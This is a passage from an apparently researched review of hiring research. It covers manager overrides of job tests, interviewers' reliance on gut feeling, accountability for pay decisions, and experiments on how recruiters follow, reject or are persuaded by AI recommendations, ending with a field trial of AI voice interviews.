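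Another possibility is that the greens in some months were unusually weak and managers could tell. The researchers compared applicants who were passed over for someone with a lower rating, but hired at the same place in a later month, with the people chosen ahead of them. Greens passed over for yellows stayed about 4% longer than those yellows, but this estimate is too uncertain to rely on. The differences were clearer for people passed over for reds. Greens stayed about 14% longer than the reds, and yellows about 12% longer. Applicants who were never hired might have done worse than those hired later, so the comparison may make the overrides look worse than they were.

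Managers who often overrule a test may differ from other managers in ways that affect how long their hires stay. For example, a recruiter who oversells the job would have more hires who quit in disappointment, whatever their test scores. Nobody randomly assigned managers to override more or less often, so the evidence that overriding itself shortens tenure is weaker than the evidence that the test lengthens it.

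### Does staying longer mean a better hire?

The test should look best when judged by tenure, since its supplier advertised it as a way to reduce turnover. But a manager might sensibly prefer a fast worker who leaves after two months to a slow one who stays for four.

Six of the firms recorded output per hour, such as calls handled or words entered, for 62,427 workers. When managers overrode the test more, the people they hired produced slightly less, though the difference could easily be chance. A one-standard-deviation increase in overriding is unlikely to have raised output by more than 1%. Managers therefore don't seem to have been accepting shorter tenure to get faster workers.

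The test didn't clearly predict output either. Red-rated hires produced about as much per hour as green-rated ones, although managers may have picked only the most promising reds. Any gain in output from introducing the test was too small to distinguish from no change. The figures also leave out people who quit during training. Validation studies judge selection by job performance, and these records don't show that the test found better performers. They show that overrides went with shorter stays and no visible gain in speed.

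In a 2026 interview, Analysis Group's *The Hiring Revolution*, Hoffman said that the pattern "was not uniform across all managers" and that firms should guide human judgement rather than replace it entirely. Some frequent overriders may be good judges, but a firm would struggle to identify them. The 445 managers hired about 200 people each after the test arrived. If workers are equally likely to leave in any month, chance could easily move the average tenure of 200 hires by 14% in either direction, more than twice the 6% difference.

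Hoffman and colleagues suggest that firms could limit overrides, give managers more feedback about their hires or tie managers' pay more closely to performance. The last is a kind of outcome accountability, which mostly did badly in short laboratory experiments. But these recruiters fill many similar jobs and can learn within months who has left. In this they are more like the volunteers in the ten-month forecasting tournament, where people held accountable for accuracy did best.

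A firm could instead limit overrides, which would not require written reasons. The researchers cite a theoretical paper by the economist Alex Frankel, who showed that under some conditions a firm does best by capping the number of overrides each manager may make. A manager allowed only three a month would have to save them for her clearest cases. This resembles the high threshold Grove and Meehl proposed for broken legs.

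They also warn that managers' knowledge may be more useful in skilled jobs with complex tasks. The recruiters in their study generally didn't supervise the people they hired, so they had little chance to see where their impressions had been wrong.

### How excitement becomes an argument

At elite law firms, banks and consultancies, interviewers often work alongside the people they hire. The sociologist Lauren Rivera interviewed 120 people who recruited graduates for such firms between 2006 and 2008. In *Emotions at Work* (2020), she reports that nearly 80% described using their feelings to judge candidates, although she hadn't asked about emotion. Fewer than a quarter named competence, intelligence or a technical skill as the most important quality.

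Excitement was the feeling that mattered most. A lawyer told Rivera that he liked most of the people he interviewed, but advanced only those who excited him. Competence was necessary, but a candidate with good grades and references could still be rejected because no interviewer felt enthusiastic. Excitement often came within minutes, from shared hobbies or a similar background, and affected the rest of the evaluation. A consulting partner said that interviewers who "fall in love" with a candidate early on overrate them on every dimension.

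The firms had official criteria, such as intelligence, communication skills and "fit" with existing staff. But they generally left each interviewer to decide how to measure these qualities and how much weight to give them.

For an earlier article, *Hiring as Cultural Matching*, Rivera also spent nine months as an unpaid recruiting intern at one firm. She couldn't sit in on interviews, but she talked to the interviewers afterwards and attended the meetings where they chose whom to hire. Interviewers wrote reports that recorded their impressions more than the details of the interview, and used these reports to argue for or against candidates. Interviewers who were excited about a candidate were more likely to fight for that person.

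So these selectors already had to write down reasons and defend them to colleagues. The committee could judge how well an interviewer argued, but it hadn't seen the interview and had little to go on except the interviewer's impression. If excited interviewers argue harder, a committee that goes with the best argument will be partly swayed by the interviewer's excitement.

At one firm's hiring meeting, a manager argued against a candidate who had done well on the case exercise and spoken articulately, saying that the candidate's taste for 18th-century literature and avant-garde film made him seem too intellectual for the firm. The firm didn't invite him back. Fit was a vague but official criterion, so checking the manager's reason against the firm's policy would have revealed nothing wrong.

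Rivera also showed fictional CVs to recruiters. One applicant, Blake, listed lacrosse, squash and crew among his interests. A hiring manager at a law firm that saw itself as scrappy rejected him because of them, while a recruiter at an upper-class investment bank chose him partly because he played lacrosse. In Uhlmann and Cohen's experiment on choosing a police chief, people changed how much a qualification mattered to suit the applicant. Rivera's recruiters kept the same criterion and gave it the same importance, but changed what counted as meeting it.

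The interviewers cared about fit because they worked long hours with the people they hired, thought new graduates could learn most of the work on the job, and believed that people who fitted in would stay longer. Most new hires left within four years. Rivera didn't follow the candidates into their jobs, so her research can't show whether hiring for fit made them stay longer. It also can't show that excitement caused an offer, as interviewers may have felt excited partly because a candidate was good. She observed meetings at only one firm. But the people she interviewed volunteered that they used their feelings, and few would have gained by making this up.

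### Why managers keep trusting gut feeling

Rivera's interviewees gave three justifications for relying on gut feeling. They considered it legitimate because they would have to spend their days with whoever was hired. They thought it helped them spot good people they would have missed on a CV. It was also quick, which mattered because most of them were fitting interviews around full-time client work. A structured interview takes time to prepare, and its benefits are hard for any one interviewer to see.

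Scott Highhouse argued in 2008 that two mistaken beliefs also support reliance on intuition. One is that job performance is almost perfectly predictable in principle, and the other is that experience makes people good at predicting what others will do. Someone who holds both beliefs will see a formula with a validity of .42 as a poor substitute for a veteran recruiter, even if the recruiter is less accurate.

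Neumann, Niessen and Meijer (2021), in *Implementing evidence-based assessment and selection in organizations*, searched more than 4,000 documents for studies of what makes selectors use better methods, and found 21 articles. Training and a say in designing the method were associated with more use of better methods. Feedback about results was associated with less use of formulas and similar decision procedures.

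That last finding is surprising because formulas usually predict better, and feedback should show this. Eichenauer describes a 2015 study by Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues that helps explain it. People lost much more confidence in a formula after seeing its mistakes than they lost in themselves after seeing their own. Showing managers every bad hire that a formula recommended may therefore lead them to return to intuition, even if their own choices would have been worse. For a fair comparison, managers need to see the formula's error rate and their own for the same applicants.

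Standardised methods can also affect managers' reputations. In 2016 Kevin Nolan and colleagues found that managers could expect less credit for a hiring decision when a standardised method had determined much of it. The study drew on attribution theory, which is about how people explain why things happen. Observers may credit a manager's judgement for an excellent engineer hired after a long conversation, but credit the scores if a panel chose her by adding them up.

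When an employer asks for reasons, a manager who wants credit for her judgement may prefer a decision that gives her more to explain. "I hired the person with the highest total" is a good reason, but it doesn't make her look perceptive. This is a conjecture from the findings on credit. An employer could reduce the problem by praising managers for following the procedure.

In his 2024 dissertation, Eichenauer tested what makes hiring managers want to use a selection method. Managers rated nine pairings of a method, such as an interview or a computerised assessment, with a quality it measured. Their intention to use a method depended more on how well they thought it predicted performance than on how fair they thought it was. An employer who wants managers to use structured interviews may therefore do better to show them evidence that the interviews predict performance than to appeal to fairness.

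In a second study, managers who read about a structured interview or assessment that gave them slightly more freedom were more willing to use it, as in the experiments on formulas that left users some control. They also believed that it predicted performance better. Extra discretion usually reduces the accuracy of selection or leaves it unchanged, so managers seem to have taken their own involvement as evidence of quality.

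Eichenauer varied the amount of freedom, so the study can show that freedom changed managers' opinions. But the managers were responding to descriptions of selection methods, and people who approve of a structured interview on paper may still abandon its questions once they meet an applicant they like.

### Accountability as interviewers feel it

Tsai and colleagues surveyed interviewers, most of them managers outside human resources, in 50 organisations. Those who felt more accountable were also more willing to use structured interviews. The researchers measured process accountability by asking whether interviewers had to explain to managers how they obtained important information from applicants, and outcome accountability by asking whether a supervisor would evaluate the quality of their decisions.

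Interviewers who felt more accountable were only slightly more willing to use structured interviews. Willingness correlated .13 with process accountability and .15 with outcome accountability. Of two interviewers, the one who feels more accountable is also the more willing only about 54% or 55% of the time, compared with 50% if accountability and willingness were unrelated. After the researchers controlled for the interviewer's personality, job and training, either kind of accountability explained only about an additional 1% of the variation in willingness, and agreeableness mattered more.

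The survey also can't separate the effects of the two kinds of accountability very well, because people who felt one tended to feel the other (a correlation of .60). The influence could also run the other way, since an interviewer who asks everyone the same questions and fills in a score sheet gives a supervisor something to check, and may feel more accountable as a result. Company policy could produce both structure and accountability, but only about 5% of the variation lay between organisations, which suggests that policy wasn't the main explanation.

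A one-time survey can't show whether accountability changes interviews. To find out, an employer would have to introduce a review in some departments before others, as the firms did with the job test, and record what interviewers then did.

### A company that made managers justify pay

The closest evidence from an employer's records concerns pay. Castilla (2015), in *Accounting for the Gap*, studied performance-based pay decisions for almost 9,000 employees of a large private company. Women, ethnic minorities and employees born outside the United States received smaller rewards than US-born white men with the same performance ratings, job, work unit and manager.

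In 2004 Castilla showed the company's leaders these results, and they changed the system. Senior managers had to briefly justify each employee's award on a form, with the performance rating as the main basis. A new committee checked the decisions and could change them. It also circulated internal reports on how pay related to performance ratings in each unit and division. After the change, the gap shrank. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Achieving Meritocracy in the Workplace* (2016), which summarises a later article about the company, describes the remaining differences as negligible.

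Before the change, the gap in salary growth was small in any one year, though it could add up over a career. Among employees who worked there throughout, salaries of women and of Black, Hispanic and foreign-born staff grew by about 0.4 or 0.5 percentage points less a year. Afterwards the estimated gaps ranged from 0.2 to 0.4 points and were no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. However, when Castilla counted only staff whose managers had been there both before and after the change, the estimated gaps for Black and foreign-born employees were no smaller, but much less certain. The evidence that the gaps shrank is therefore weaker than the move from "significant" to "not significant" suggests.

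The company introduced the forms, the committee and the reports together, so nobody can tell how much each contributed. A manager who knows that a committee can change her decision may behave differently from one who only has to write a paragraph. The managers also knew that the company had found a gap and wanted it closed. The study didn't compare the company with a similar one that lacked the new system, so other changes during those years may account for part of the result. Follow-up interviews with managers and executives suggested that both accountability and openness had helped, but the interviewees were running the system themselves and weren't neutral judges of it.

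The study applies to hiring only by analogy, because managers were dividing money among people whose work the company had already rated. The committee could therefore compare each award with a rating to check whether managers treated people with the same rating alike. This tested consistency, so if the ratings were unfair, the new system would have carried that unfairness into pay. Castilla found that the pattern of ratings stayed much the same, which suggests that bias did not move from pay into ratings, but the ratings could still have been inaccurate.

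A hiring committee usually has nothing comparable to check a decision against, because applicants haven't yet done the job. If interviewers scored every applicant on the same criteria before anyone chose, the committee could ask why a manager had passed over someone with a higher total, and check whether that happened more often to women or to members of minorities. At the firms Rivera studied, each interviewer decided what fit meant, so a committee would have had only the interviewers' impressions to compare.

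## Experiments with people who receive AI recommendations

Managers who often overruled the job test hired people who left sooner, so overruling can do harm. Never overruling also does harm, because the employer then acts on every mistake the software makes. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice too readily, and algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject it too readily. Experiments on hiring have found both, sometimes in the same people.

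### What each error costs

Suppose an AI system recommends interviewing or rejecting each of 100 applicants and is right about 80 of them. A recruiter sees every recommendation and makes the final decision. She will get more than 80 decisions right only if she overrides more wrong recommendations than right ones.

| Invented recruiter | Good advice rejected (of 80) | Bad advice rejected (of 20) | Final decisions right |
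|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0 | 0 | 80 |
| Rejects one recommendation in five at random | 16 | 4 | 68 |
| Sceptical | 24 | 14 | 70 |
| Trusting | 4 | 5 | 81 |
| Selective | 4 | 12 | 88 |

The sceptical recruiter catches 14 of the 20 mistakes, more than anyone else in the table, but scores ten points lower than the system alone. The trusting recruiter lets 15 mistakes through and scores one point higher than the system.

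This happens because the system gives four times as much good advice as bad. To improve on its results, a recruiter has to be more than four times as likely to reject a bad recommendation as a good one. In general, if the system is right in a share a of cases, she has to be more than a/(1 − a) times as likely to do so. That threshold is 1.5 for a system that is right 60% of the time, 4 at 80% and 19 at 95%. A recruiter whose overrides improved last year's results may therefore worsen those of a more accurate system this year, even if her skill hasn't changed.

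The totals count all mistakes equally. If most of the system's 20 mistakes are rejections of good older applicants, a recruiter who catches them improves fairness more than her total shows.

### Recruiters with better and worse AI

In an early test, *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), Fabrizio Dell'Acqua hired 181 freelance recruiters to read 44 applications each for a software job. They had to choose whom to interview based only on mathematical ability, and earned a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. The applicants' details came from an international survey that had also tested people's maths, so Dell'Acqua knew which applicants deserved an interview.

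He randomly assigned recruiters to one of three AI systems or to none, and told them how accurate their system was. They practised on 12 applications with feedback. The results cover the other 32 applications and include only the 162 recruiters who passed an attention check.

| AI system | How often recruiters followed it | Recruiters' final decisions right | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|---|
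| None | – | 72% | 20 |
| Right about 75% of the time | 53% | 75% | 30 |
| Right about 85% of the time | 74% | 74% | 19 |
| Almost always right | 85% | 85% | 19 |

Recruiters with the 75% system spent about ten seconds longer on each application than anyone else. Dell'Acqua explains this with a model in which checking an application takes effort. Suppose a recruiter finds checking worthwhile only if there is more than a 10% chance that the recommendation is wrong. She will check when the recommendation seems 75% likely to be right, but not when it seems 95% likely. If anyone who checks finds the right answer, as the model also assumes, a weaker system can lead to better decisions because it keeps people checking.

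Much of the argument depends on this assumption, and the recruiters without AI were right only 72% of the time. A recruiter with that record can improve on a system that is 85% accurate only if she can tell which of its recommendations are wrong. Dell'Acqua expects the tension to remain in a more realistic model, though with a smaller penalty for good systems.

His data support the claim about effort better than the claim about accuracy. The one-point gap in correct decisions between the 75% and 85% systems could easily be chance (p = .52). The gap was clearer, though still borderline, on a ten-point score that included recruiters' confidence (7.4 against 7.2). Recruiters with the 85% system spent about as long on each application as those with no AI, so they were inattentive only compared with those using the 75% system.

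Recruiters made far more mistakes by rejecting good recommendations than by accepting bad ones. Accepting every recommendation would have made 85% of their decisions right, 11 percentage points more than they achieved. By a rough calculation from the published averages, they rejected good advice in about 18 of every 100 decisions and accepted bad advice in about 7. They were about 2.4 times as likely to reject a bad recommendation as a good one, but needed to be 5.7 times as likely to match the accuracy of accepting everything. The same calculation for the 75% system implies that recruiters caught nearly all of its mistakes, which is hard to believe, so the exact split between the two kinds of mistake deserves little weight.

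Even the recruiters who knew that their system was right more than 99% of the time rejected about 15% of its recommendations. With this system, more experienced recruiters were right slightly less often than less experienced ones (84% against 87%), but they did slightly better with the system that was right 75% of the time. Both differences could be due to chance, but the pattern resembles that of the experienced forecasters who discounted an algorithm's advice.

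This experiment used prediction models that software engineers had built from survey data. Recruiters now also work with language models that write out their reasoning, so the percentages are out of date, but the condition for a useful override hasn't changed.

### Following biased recommendations

In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson, Sim and colleagues studied what happens when candidates are about equally good and the AI system prefers one race, whereas Dell'Acqua's recruiters had a right answer to find. The 528 participants lived in the United States and weren't selected for recruitment experience. For each vacancy, they had four minutes to pick three of five men to interview. Two were white, and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic. The fifth was unqualified and was included partly to disguise the study's purpose. Participants who avoided him had to pick two men from one group and one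 from the other.

The researchers simulated the recommendations. For moderate bias, they had three language models rank CVs and copied the rates at which the models favoured white candidates. For severe bias, the system recommended only white candidates or only non-white candidates. The table shows the results for eight high-status jobs, such as construction manager and nurse practitioner.

| AI recommendations | Share favouring white candidates | Participants who picked mostly white candidates |
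|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Unbiased | 50% | 49% |
| Moderately biased towards white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Moderately biased against white candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Severely biased towards white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Severely biased against white candidates | 0% | 9% |

Without AI, participants showed no racial preference. With it, they followed moderately biased recommendations almost exactly, whichever group the AI favoured, and resisted severely biased ones only a little. Their hiring experience, familiarity with AI and attitudes to race made no clear difference. Even participants who called the recommendations poor followed them to some extent. In one condition with severe bias, these participants were about 45 percentage points less likely to favour white candidates than they had been without AI.

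Participants had been told only that the researchers wanted to know whether AI recommendations resembled people's choices and saved time, which may have encouraged them to follow the recommendations. They also earned a flat fee, so their choices did not affect their pay. Participants who took a test of unconscious racial associations before choosing followed stereotypes about 13% less, though none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant.

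Because the four qualified candidates were about equally good, participants could follow the system without choosing a worse candidate. Anyone asked to explain a choice could truthfully have written that the candidate was well qualified. As in the police chief experiment, the bias appears only when someone counts choices across many vacancies.

This matters because human review is the usual safeguard. In the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), lead author Kyra Wilson cites a survey in which 80% of organisations using AI hiring tools said they reject nobody without human review.

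The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested that safeguard on 1,411 people who work in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, 2024). Each saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. The applicants were real people. Job applicants had earlier added up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes, and loan applicants had decided how much of an investment's proceeds to return to the lender. The professionals earned more if they chose applicants who had solved more sums or repaid more.

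Some professionals decided alone, while others had recommendations from either a "generic" AI system that used gender and nationality or a "fair" one that left them out. Those with recommendations knew which kind of system they had, and saw plus and minus signs showing how each characteristic affected an applicant's grade. The generic systems strongly favoured men and, less strongly, Germans.

The professionals were equally likely to follow the generic system and the fair one, so their oversight didn't prevent the generic system's discrimination. The fair system reduced gender bias but not nationality bias. Before choosing, participants had stated which kinds of applicant they preferred, and Germans and Italians each tended to prefer their own nationality. These preferences affected their choices about as much with AI recommendations as without them.

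The advice seems to have influenced people without replacing their own preferences. That would explain how the same group could make both errors. The professionals moved towards the generic system's discriminatory recommendations, and departed from the fair system's recommendations when these conflicted with what they already wanted.

Their pay may have contributed. The generic hiring system was right about 91% of applicants and the fair one about 85%, though the researchers didn't check either on a separate set of people. A professional who wanted to earn the most therefore had some reason to follow the generic system, even knowing that it discriminated. In interviews afterwards, participants said they would put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness if the two conflicted. They also asked for better guidance on when to override the AI's recommendations. EU Policy Lab's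 *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's summary of the research, recommends such guidance and suggests giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases.

### Refusing to hand over the decision

*Aversion to Hiring Algorithms*, by Dargnies, Hakimov and Kübler (*Management Science*, January 2026), reports an experiment in which showing managers data on their own performance made some of them more willing to use an algorithm. The detailed figures below come from the 2022 working paper.

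Online participants played workers who solved visual puzzles, counted zeros in grids, and then did a "job" that mixed the two. Another 754 participants played managers. Each saw the results of 20 workers and then chose the better worker in 20 new pairs, knowing only each worker's sex and scores on the two earlier tasks. Managers earned £2 if one of their decisions, picked at random, was right. After making their choices, they could keep them or let an algorithm's choices count instead.

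The algorithm was a weighted sum, with weights estimated from data on more than 200 workers. It picked the better worker in 66.9% of pairs, compared with 55.9% for the managers. Yet only 34.1% of managers let it make the decision.

Dargnies and colleagues tried two ways of persuading managers to delegate hiring choices to an algorithm. Showing some managers the formula made no difference, with 32.2% delegating. The researchers told others how many of their own 20 choices had been right and whether they had overestimated themselves. In this group 49.8% delegated, and the increase came from managers who would gain by delegating.

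Half of the managers still refused to delegate. If those who delegated were of average ability, feedback raised the overall share of right choices from about 59.7% to 61.4%. Every manager could have reached 66.9% by delegating.

Earlier research had linked feedback about results to less use of formulas. Dargnies and colleagues may have found the opposite because they told managers about their own mistakes but not the algorithm's.

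The experiment probably overstates how much managers lose by relying on themselves. The managers were ordinary online participants, and the researchers chose pairs with similar scores. Half of the pairs were a man and a woman with almost the same scores. The algorithm had learned that women did slightly better on the job task than men with equal scores, so it chose women 84.9% of the time. In real hiring, that would be sex discrimination in much of the world. Managers also had to delegate all of their decisions or none, whereas most recruiters can accept some recommendations and reject others.

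When workers could choose whether an algorithm or a human manager would judge them, 47% chose the algorithm. The share was 59% when the algorithm did not take their sex into account.

### Reasons given by the machine

Employers and regulators often hope that explaining a machine's advice, for example by showing managers the formula, will help people tell good advice from bad and so override it more selectively. An explanation can also simply persuade people to follow more advice, both good and bad.

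Kalff and Simbeck (2025), in *Explained, yet misunderstood*, tested 410 human resources managers in Germany on a copy of a commercial dashboard that ranked applicants. The first version gave the top candidate an A grade without explaining why, although lower-ranked applicants matched the required skills better. After judging it, each manager saw a version that explained the ranking by showing the features that counted most, what would have changed the result, or the general ranking criteria.

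All three explanations made managers rate the dashboard as more helpful and trustworthy, by 0.2 or 0.3 points on average. To measure understanding, the researchers asked whether five statements about the dashboard were true, false or impossible to tell. Guessing would get about 1.7 right. Most groups averaged between 2 and 3 before seeing explanations, and the explanations mostly didn't raise their scores. Managers with little knowledge of AI did worse after seeing the explanation of what would have changed the result, falling from 2.93 to 2.36.

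The exception was a group of managers who rated their knowledge of AI highly and saw the most important features. Their score rose from 1.98 to 3.35. But 1.98 was oddly low compared with the scores of similar groups looking at the same dashboard, so part of the rise may only be a return to normal.

People who feel they understand an explanation also often don't. In *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*, Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 35 human resources employees and 35 job seekers a dashboard showing how often a job-matching algorithm suggested vacancies to different groups. Most participants identified the most disadvantaged group, and those who spent longer on the task did better. But those who felt they understood the dashboard's fairness measures had mostly seen such measures before, whether or not they scored well on questions about them. The typical score was only 43%,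 even after using the dashboard.

This gives some support to counting decisions instead of reading reasons. People with no technical training could find a bias when they saw totals for each group, which Wilson and colleagues' participants never saw.

Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, directly tested how explanations affect decisions, with 752 online participants acting as hiring managers. An AI system built on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended hiring or rejecting each candidate. Some participants saw only a message that the AI was thinking. Others watched a short or a long version of its reasoning appear word by word.

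For 20 candidates, participants and the system had the same information: scores for education and experience. For another 20, participants also saw a score for personality fit, which represented what a manager learns by meeting someone. The researchers told them that the system didn't have this score. Fit was the most useful of the three scores, with a weight of 1.5 in the formula that determined the right answers, compared with 1.2 for experience and 1 for education.

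| What participants saw | Agreed with AI when both had the same facts | Agreed when only they knew the fit score | Accuracy gained from the fit score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 88.7% | 77.3% | 18.2 points |
| Short reasoning | 90.0% | 81.3% | 16.2 points |
| Long reasoning | 90.7% | 81.7% | 15.0 points |

Participants in every group used the fit score and performed better as a result. Those who saw reasoning used it less, even though they knew what the system was missing. A short argument was nearly as persuasive as a long one.

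Chen and colleagues describe this as crowding out. However, the last column measures improvement over the candidates without a fit score, and reasoning had modestly improved accuracy on those because following the system was a good idea. Part of the smaller gain may therefore come from a higher baseline. The rise of about four points in agreement with the system when participants had more information than it did is more direct evidence of crowding out, since the researchers had designed the task so that a person with the fit score would outperform the system.

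Whether crowding out does harm also depends on what the person knows. Fit mattered in this experiment because the researchers included it in the formula. A manager's sense of fit may be closer to the enthusiasm for lacrosse among Rivera's interviewers, or to the impressions that students in Dana and colleagues' study formed from random answers. If a persuasive AI led a manager to disregard such feelings, selection might improve.

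These experiments provide weak evidence that explanations help people catch errors. *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, an article by researchers in The Parliament Magazine, reports an experiment in which people didn't learn to disregard poor recommendations, even with an explanation of how the algorithm worked.

### Why justifying only overrides favours agreement

A recruiter may receive explanations with AI advice, and her employer may also require her to give reasons of her own. Dell'Acqua, Wilson, Dargnies, Gaudeul, Chen and their colleagues all let participants accept or reject advice without writing an explanation, so their results are only indirect evidence about the effect of requiring reasons. They can be read alongside the finding that people who expected to justify their procedure gave more valid interview ratings.

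An employer who asks for reasons only for overrides leaves the recruiter free to disagree but changes what she gains by disagreeing. Count a right decision as worth 1 and a wrong one as worth 0, and let k be the cost of filling in the form, on the same scale. If she thinks there is a probability p that the recommendation is wrong, overriding it is worth p − k to her and accepting it is worth 1 − p. She should override only if

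p > (1 + k)/2.

With no form, she overrides whenever she thinks the system is more likely wrong than right. If she has to write reasons only when she overrides, she must be 60% sure the system is wrong when k is .2, and 75% sure when k is .5. If she has to write reasons for accepting as well, k is subtracted from the value of both options and the threshold returns to 50%.

Even a short form asking for reasons could discourage recruiters from overriding a recommendation. Recruiters in Dell'Acqua's experiment spent about 20 seconds on each application, so a two-minute form would take six times as long as the judgement itself. Recruiters may also worry about being blamed for a bad hire, since they would have signed an explanation for overriding the software instead of being able to blame it for a bad recommendation.

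Having to fill in a form to override a recommendation can also discourage a recruiter from checking applications. In Dell'Acqua's model, checking an application is worthwhile only because it might reveal a wrong recommendation. Suppose 15% of recommendations are wrong, checking always reveals the mistake, and finding one is worth 1 to her. Without a form, checking is worth .15 on average. If the form takes .2 of effort, each mistake she finds is worth only .8, so checking is worth .12. If checking takes .13 of effort, she checks without the form and stops when the employer introduces it.

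Whether a higher threshold helps depends on how well calibrated the recruiter is. The form makes a well-calibrated recruiter accept recommendations that she rightly thinks are probably wrong. But if she is overconfident, and is right only 40% of the time when she feels 60% sure, it prevents harmful overrides. The managers who overestimated themselves in Dargnies and colleagues' experiment would be good candidates for such a form.

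Suppose a recruiter receives 80 good recommendations and 20 bad ones. She rejects 16 of the good ones and 8 of the bad ones, so she makes 72 right decisions. A form that halves both kinds of rejection raises her total to 76. A second recruiter, with a less accurate system, receives 60 good recommendations and 40 bad ones. She rejects 12 of the good ones and 24 of the bad ones, so she also makes 72 right decisions, but the same form lowers her total to 66. In both cases, the employer would see overrides fall by half.

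The content of their reasons could help distinguish the two recruiters. In the airline ticket experiment, participants had only the facts the system had, and their overrides reduced accuracy. Chen and colleagues' participants had a fact that the system lacked, and using it raised their accuracy by 15 points or more. A form with the question "What do you know that the system didn't?" would allow reasons based on new information and make it harder to justify an override that only reweighs the same facts. It would also give the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment the guidance they asked for. But a recruiter with a strong preference could still present her impression of the applicant as a fact.

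### Reasons for accepting, and deciding first

An employer could instead require reasons for every decision. In principle, this removes the bias towards agreement, but agreeing may still be easier. If the system displays its reasoning, a recruiter can copy it to justify accepting the recommendation, but she has to write her own reasons for rejecting it. Chen and colleagues cite earlier work on evaluating early-stage innovations, which found that a language model's after-the-fact justifications could hinder human oversight.

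A less demanding rule would ask for reasons on a random tenth of decisions, whether recruiters agreed or disagreed with the AI. Both choices would then take the same expected effort, and recruiters wouldn't know in advance which decisions someone would review. Hoffmann and colleagues used a similar rule in their experiment with invented bugs, and it made no detectable difference to accuracy. But their participants had no AI recommendations to defer to, so such a rule might do more for recruiters who have stopped reading applications.

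Employers could also require recruiters to record their own decision, with reasons, before they see the recommendation, so that it can't supply those reasons. All of Chen and colleagues' participants decided first, and seeing the system's reasoning still moved them towards its recommendation. Deciding first therefore doesn't fully prevent persuasion. The experiment can't show whether it reduces persuasion, because no participant skipped that step.

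Deciding first could also make recruiters more likely to resist sound recommendations, preserving their mistakes along with their knowledge. In the 1989 experiment on political opinions, people who had already taken a position used their thinking to defend it. A recruiter who has just written a paragraph in favour of an applicant may likewise be slower to accept a sound recommendation to reject him.

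Having recruiters record a decision before they see the system's recommendation has one clear advantage, because it shows when they change their minds. Suppose a recruiter is right about 70 applicants in 100 on her own and her system is right about 80, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree about 38 applicants, and the system will be right about 24 of those. If the employer sees only her final decisions, and these match the system's recommendations 95% of the time, it can't tell whether she agreed or gave way. With her first decisions on file, it can see that she gave way in 33 of the 38 disagreements. Without any extra information about the applicants, this is close to her best policy, though it may look like negligence, since the system is right in 63% of their disagreements. Once the employer learns how some of the hires turned out, it can also check whether the five cases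 in which she held out were well chosen.

A record of a recruiter's first decision is useful only if she made that decision herself. Surati, Bellini and Black (2026), in *Resume-ing Control*, interviewed 22 recruiting professionals in the United States, who generally believed that they had the final say. But many of them also used generative AI to define the job, write the interview rubric or summarise what candidates had said. A recruiter who writes down her own view after reading an AI summary of the interview has already taken advice from the AI, even though she has seen no recommendation.

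## AI screening in real recruitment and the legal duty to explain

Some employers have AI software conduct the interview, rather than only summarise it for recruiters, and leave the decision to a person. Two research teams have tried this with applicants for real jobs, and lawmakers have begun to regulate what the person who decides must do.

### 70,000 applications for customer service jobs

Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, ran the larger trial with PSG Global Solutions, a firm that recruits customer service staff in the Philippines for big American and European companies. Between March and June 2025, the firm received 70,884 applications, of which 67,056 were eligible. The researchers randomly assigned 40,103 of these to an AI voice agent and 13,557 to a human recruiter. The other 13,396 applicants could choose between the two.

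The recruiters and the voice agent followed the same interview guide, which listed up to 14 topics, from commuting to career goals, and allowed follow-up questions. A full interview took 10 to 20 minutes. The agent told applicants at the start that it was an AI and that a person would make the decision. Applicants then took a test of English and analytical skills. For both kinds of interview, a human recruiter reviewed the recording, transcript and test results, rated the interview on a three-point scale, wrote a short justification and decided whether to offer a job, with no recommendation from the software.

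| Out of every 1,000 applicants | Human interviewer | AI interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Received an offer | 87 | 97 |
| Started the job | 56 | 66 |
| Still employed a month later | 46 | 54 |

None of these differences is likely to be due to chance, and the firm's recruiters hadn't expected them. In a survey, 61% predicted that the AI interviews would be worse, and 48% that people hired after an AI interview would be less likely to stay.

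The widely reported finding that AI interviews raised retention by 17% is based on the last row. About 70% of that gain comes from recruiters making more offers, and the rest from a larger share of people with offers turning up for work. Among people who started work, 82% in both groups were still there a month later.

The extra hires stayed as long as the others, which is a good sign because hiring more people from the same pool normally means accepting some weaker ones. Either recruiters had better information after AI interviews, or they had been turning away people who would have stayed just as long. Recruiters did rate AI-interviewed applicants more generously, giving fewer low scores, more medium ones and the same share of high ones. The trial can't separate the two explanations, because nobody knows how the rejected applicants would have done.

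Later results are consistent with these findings. In a revised version, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) report that people hired after AI interviews were no less productive. In Chicago Booth Review's *AI Job Interviews Lead to Better Outcomes*, published in November 2026, Jabarian says the retention advantage lasted up to four months. If he is again counting everyone who applied, this advantage too may mostly reflect the larger number of hires. Poets&Quants for Execs' *AI Did The Job Interview. The Results Shocked Everyone* says the team was launching follow-up experiments, including some on interviews that combine AI and people.

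The AI interviews also had drawbacks. About 5% of applicants ended the interview because they didn't want to talk to an AI, and technical problems affected another 7%. According to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*, recruiters needed about twice as long to review an AI-led interview as one of their own, presumably because they hadn't been there. Of the applicants who could choose, 78% picked the AI, and they had lower test scores than those who picked a person.

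Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post at the firm after the study ended, but he and Henkel had registered their plan in advance, and the firm had no role in the analysis. The jobs were unusual, with very high turnover and a steady stream of vacancies. Jabarian says in Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* that voice AI probably suits high-volume, structured roles best for now.

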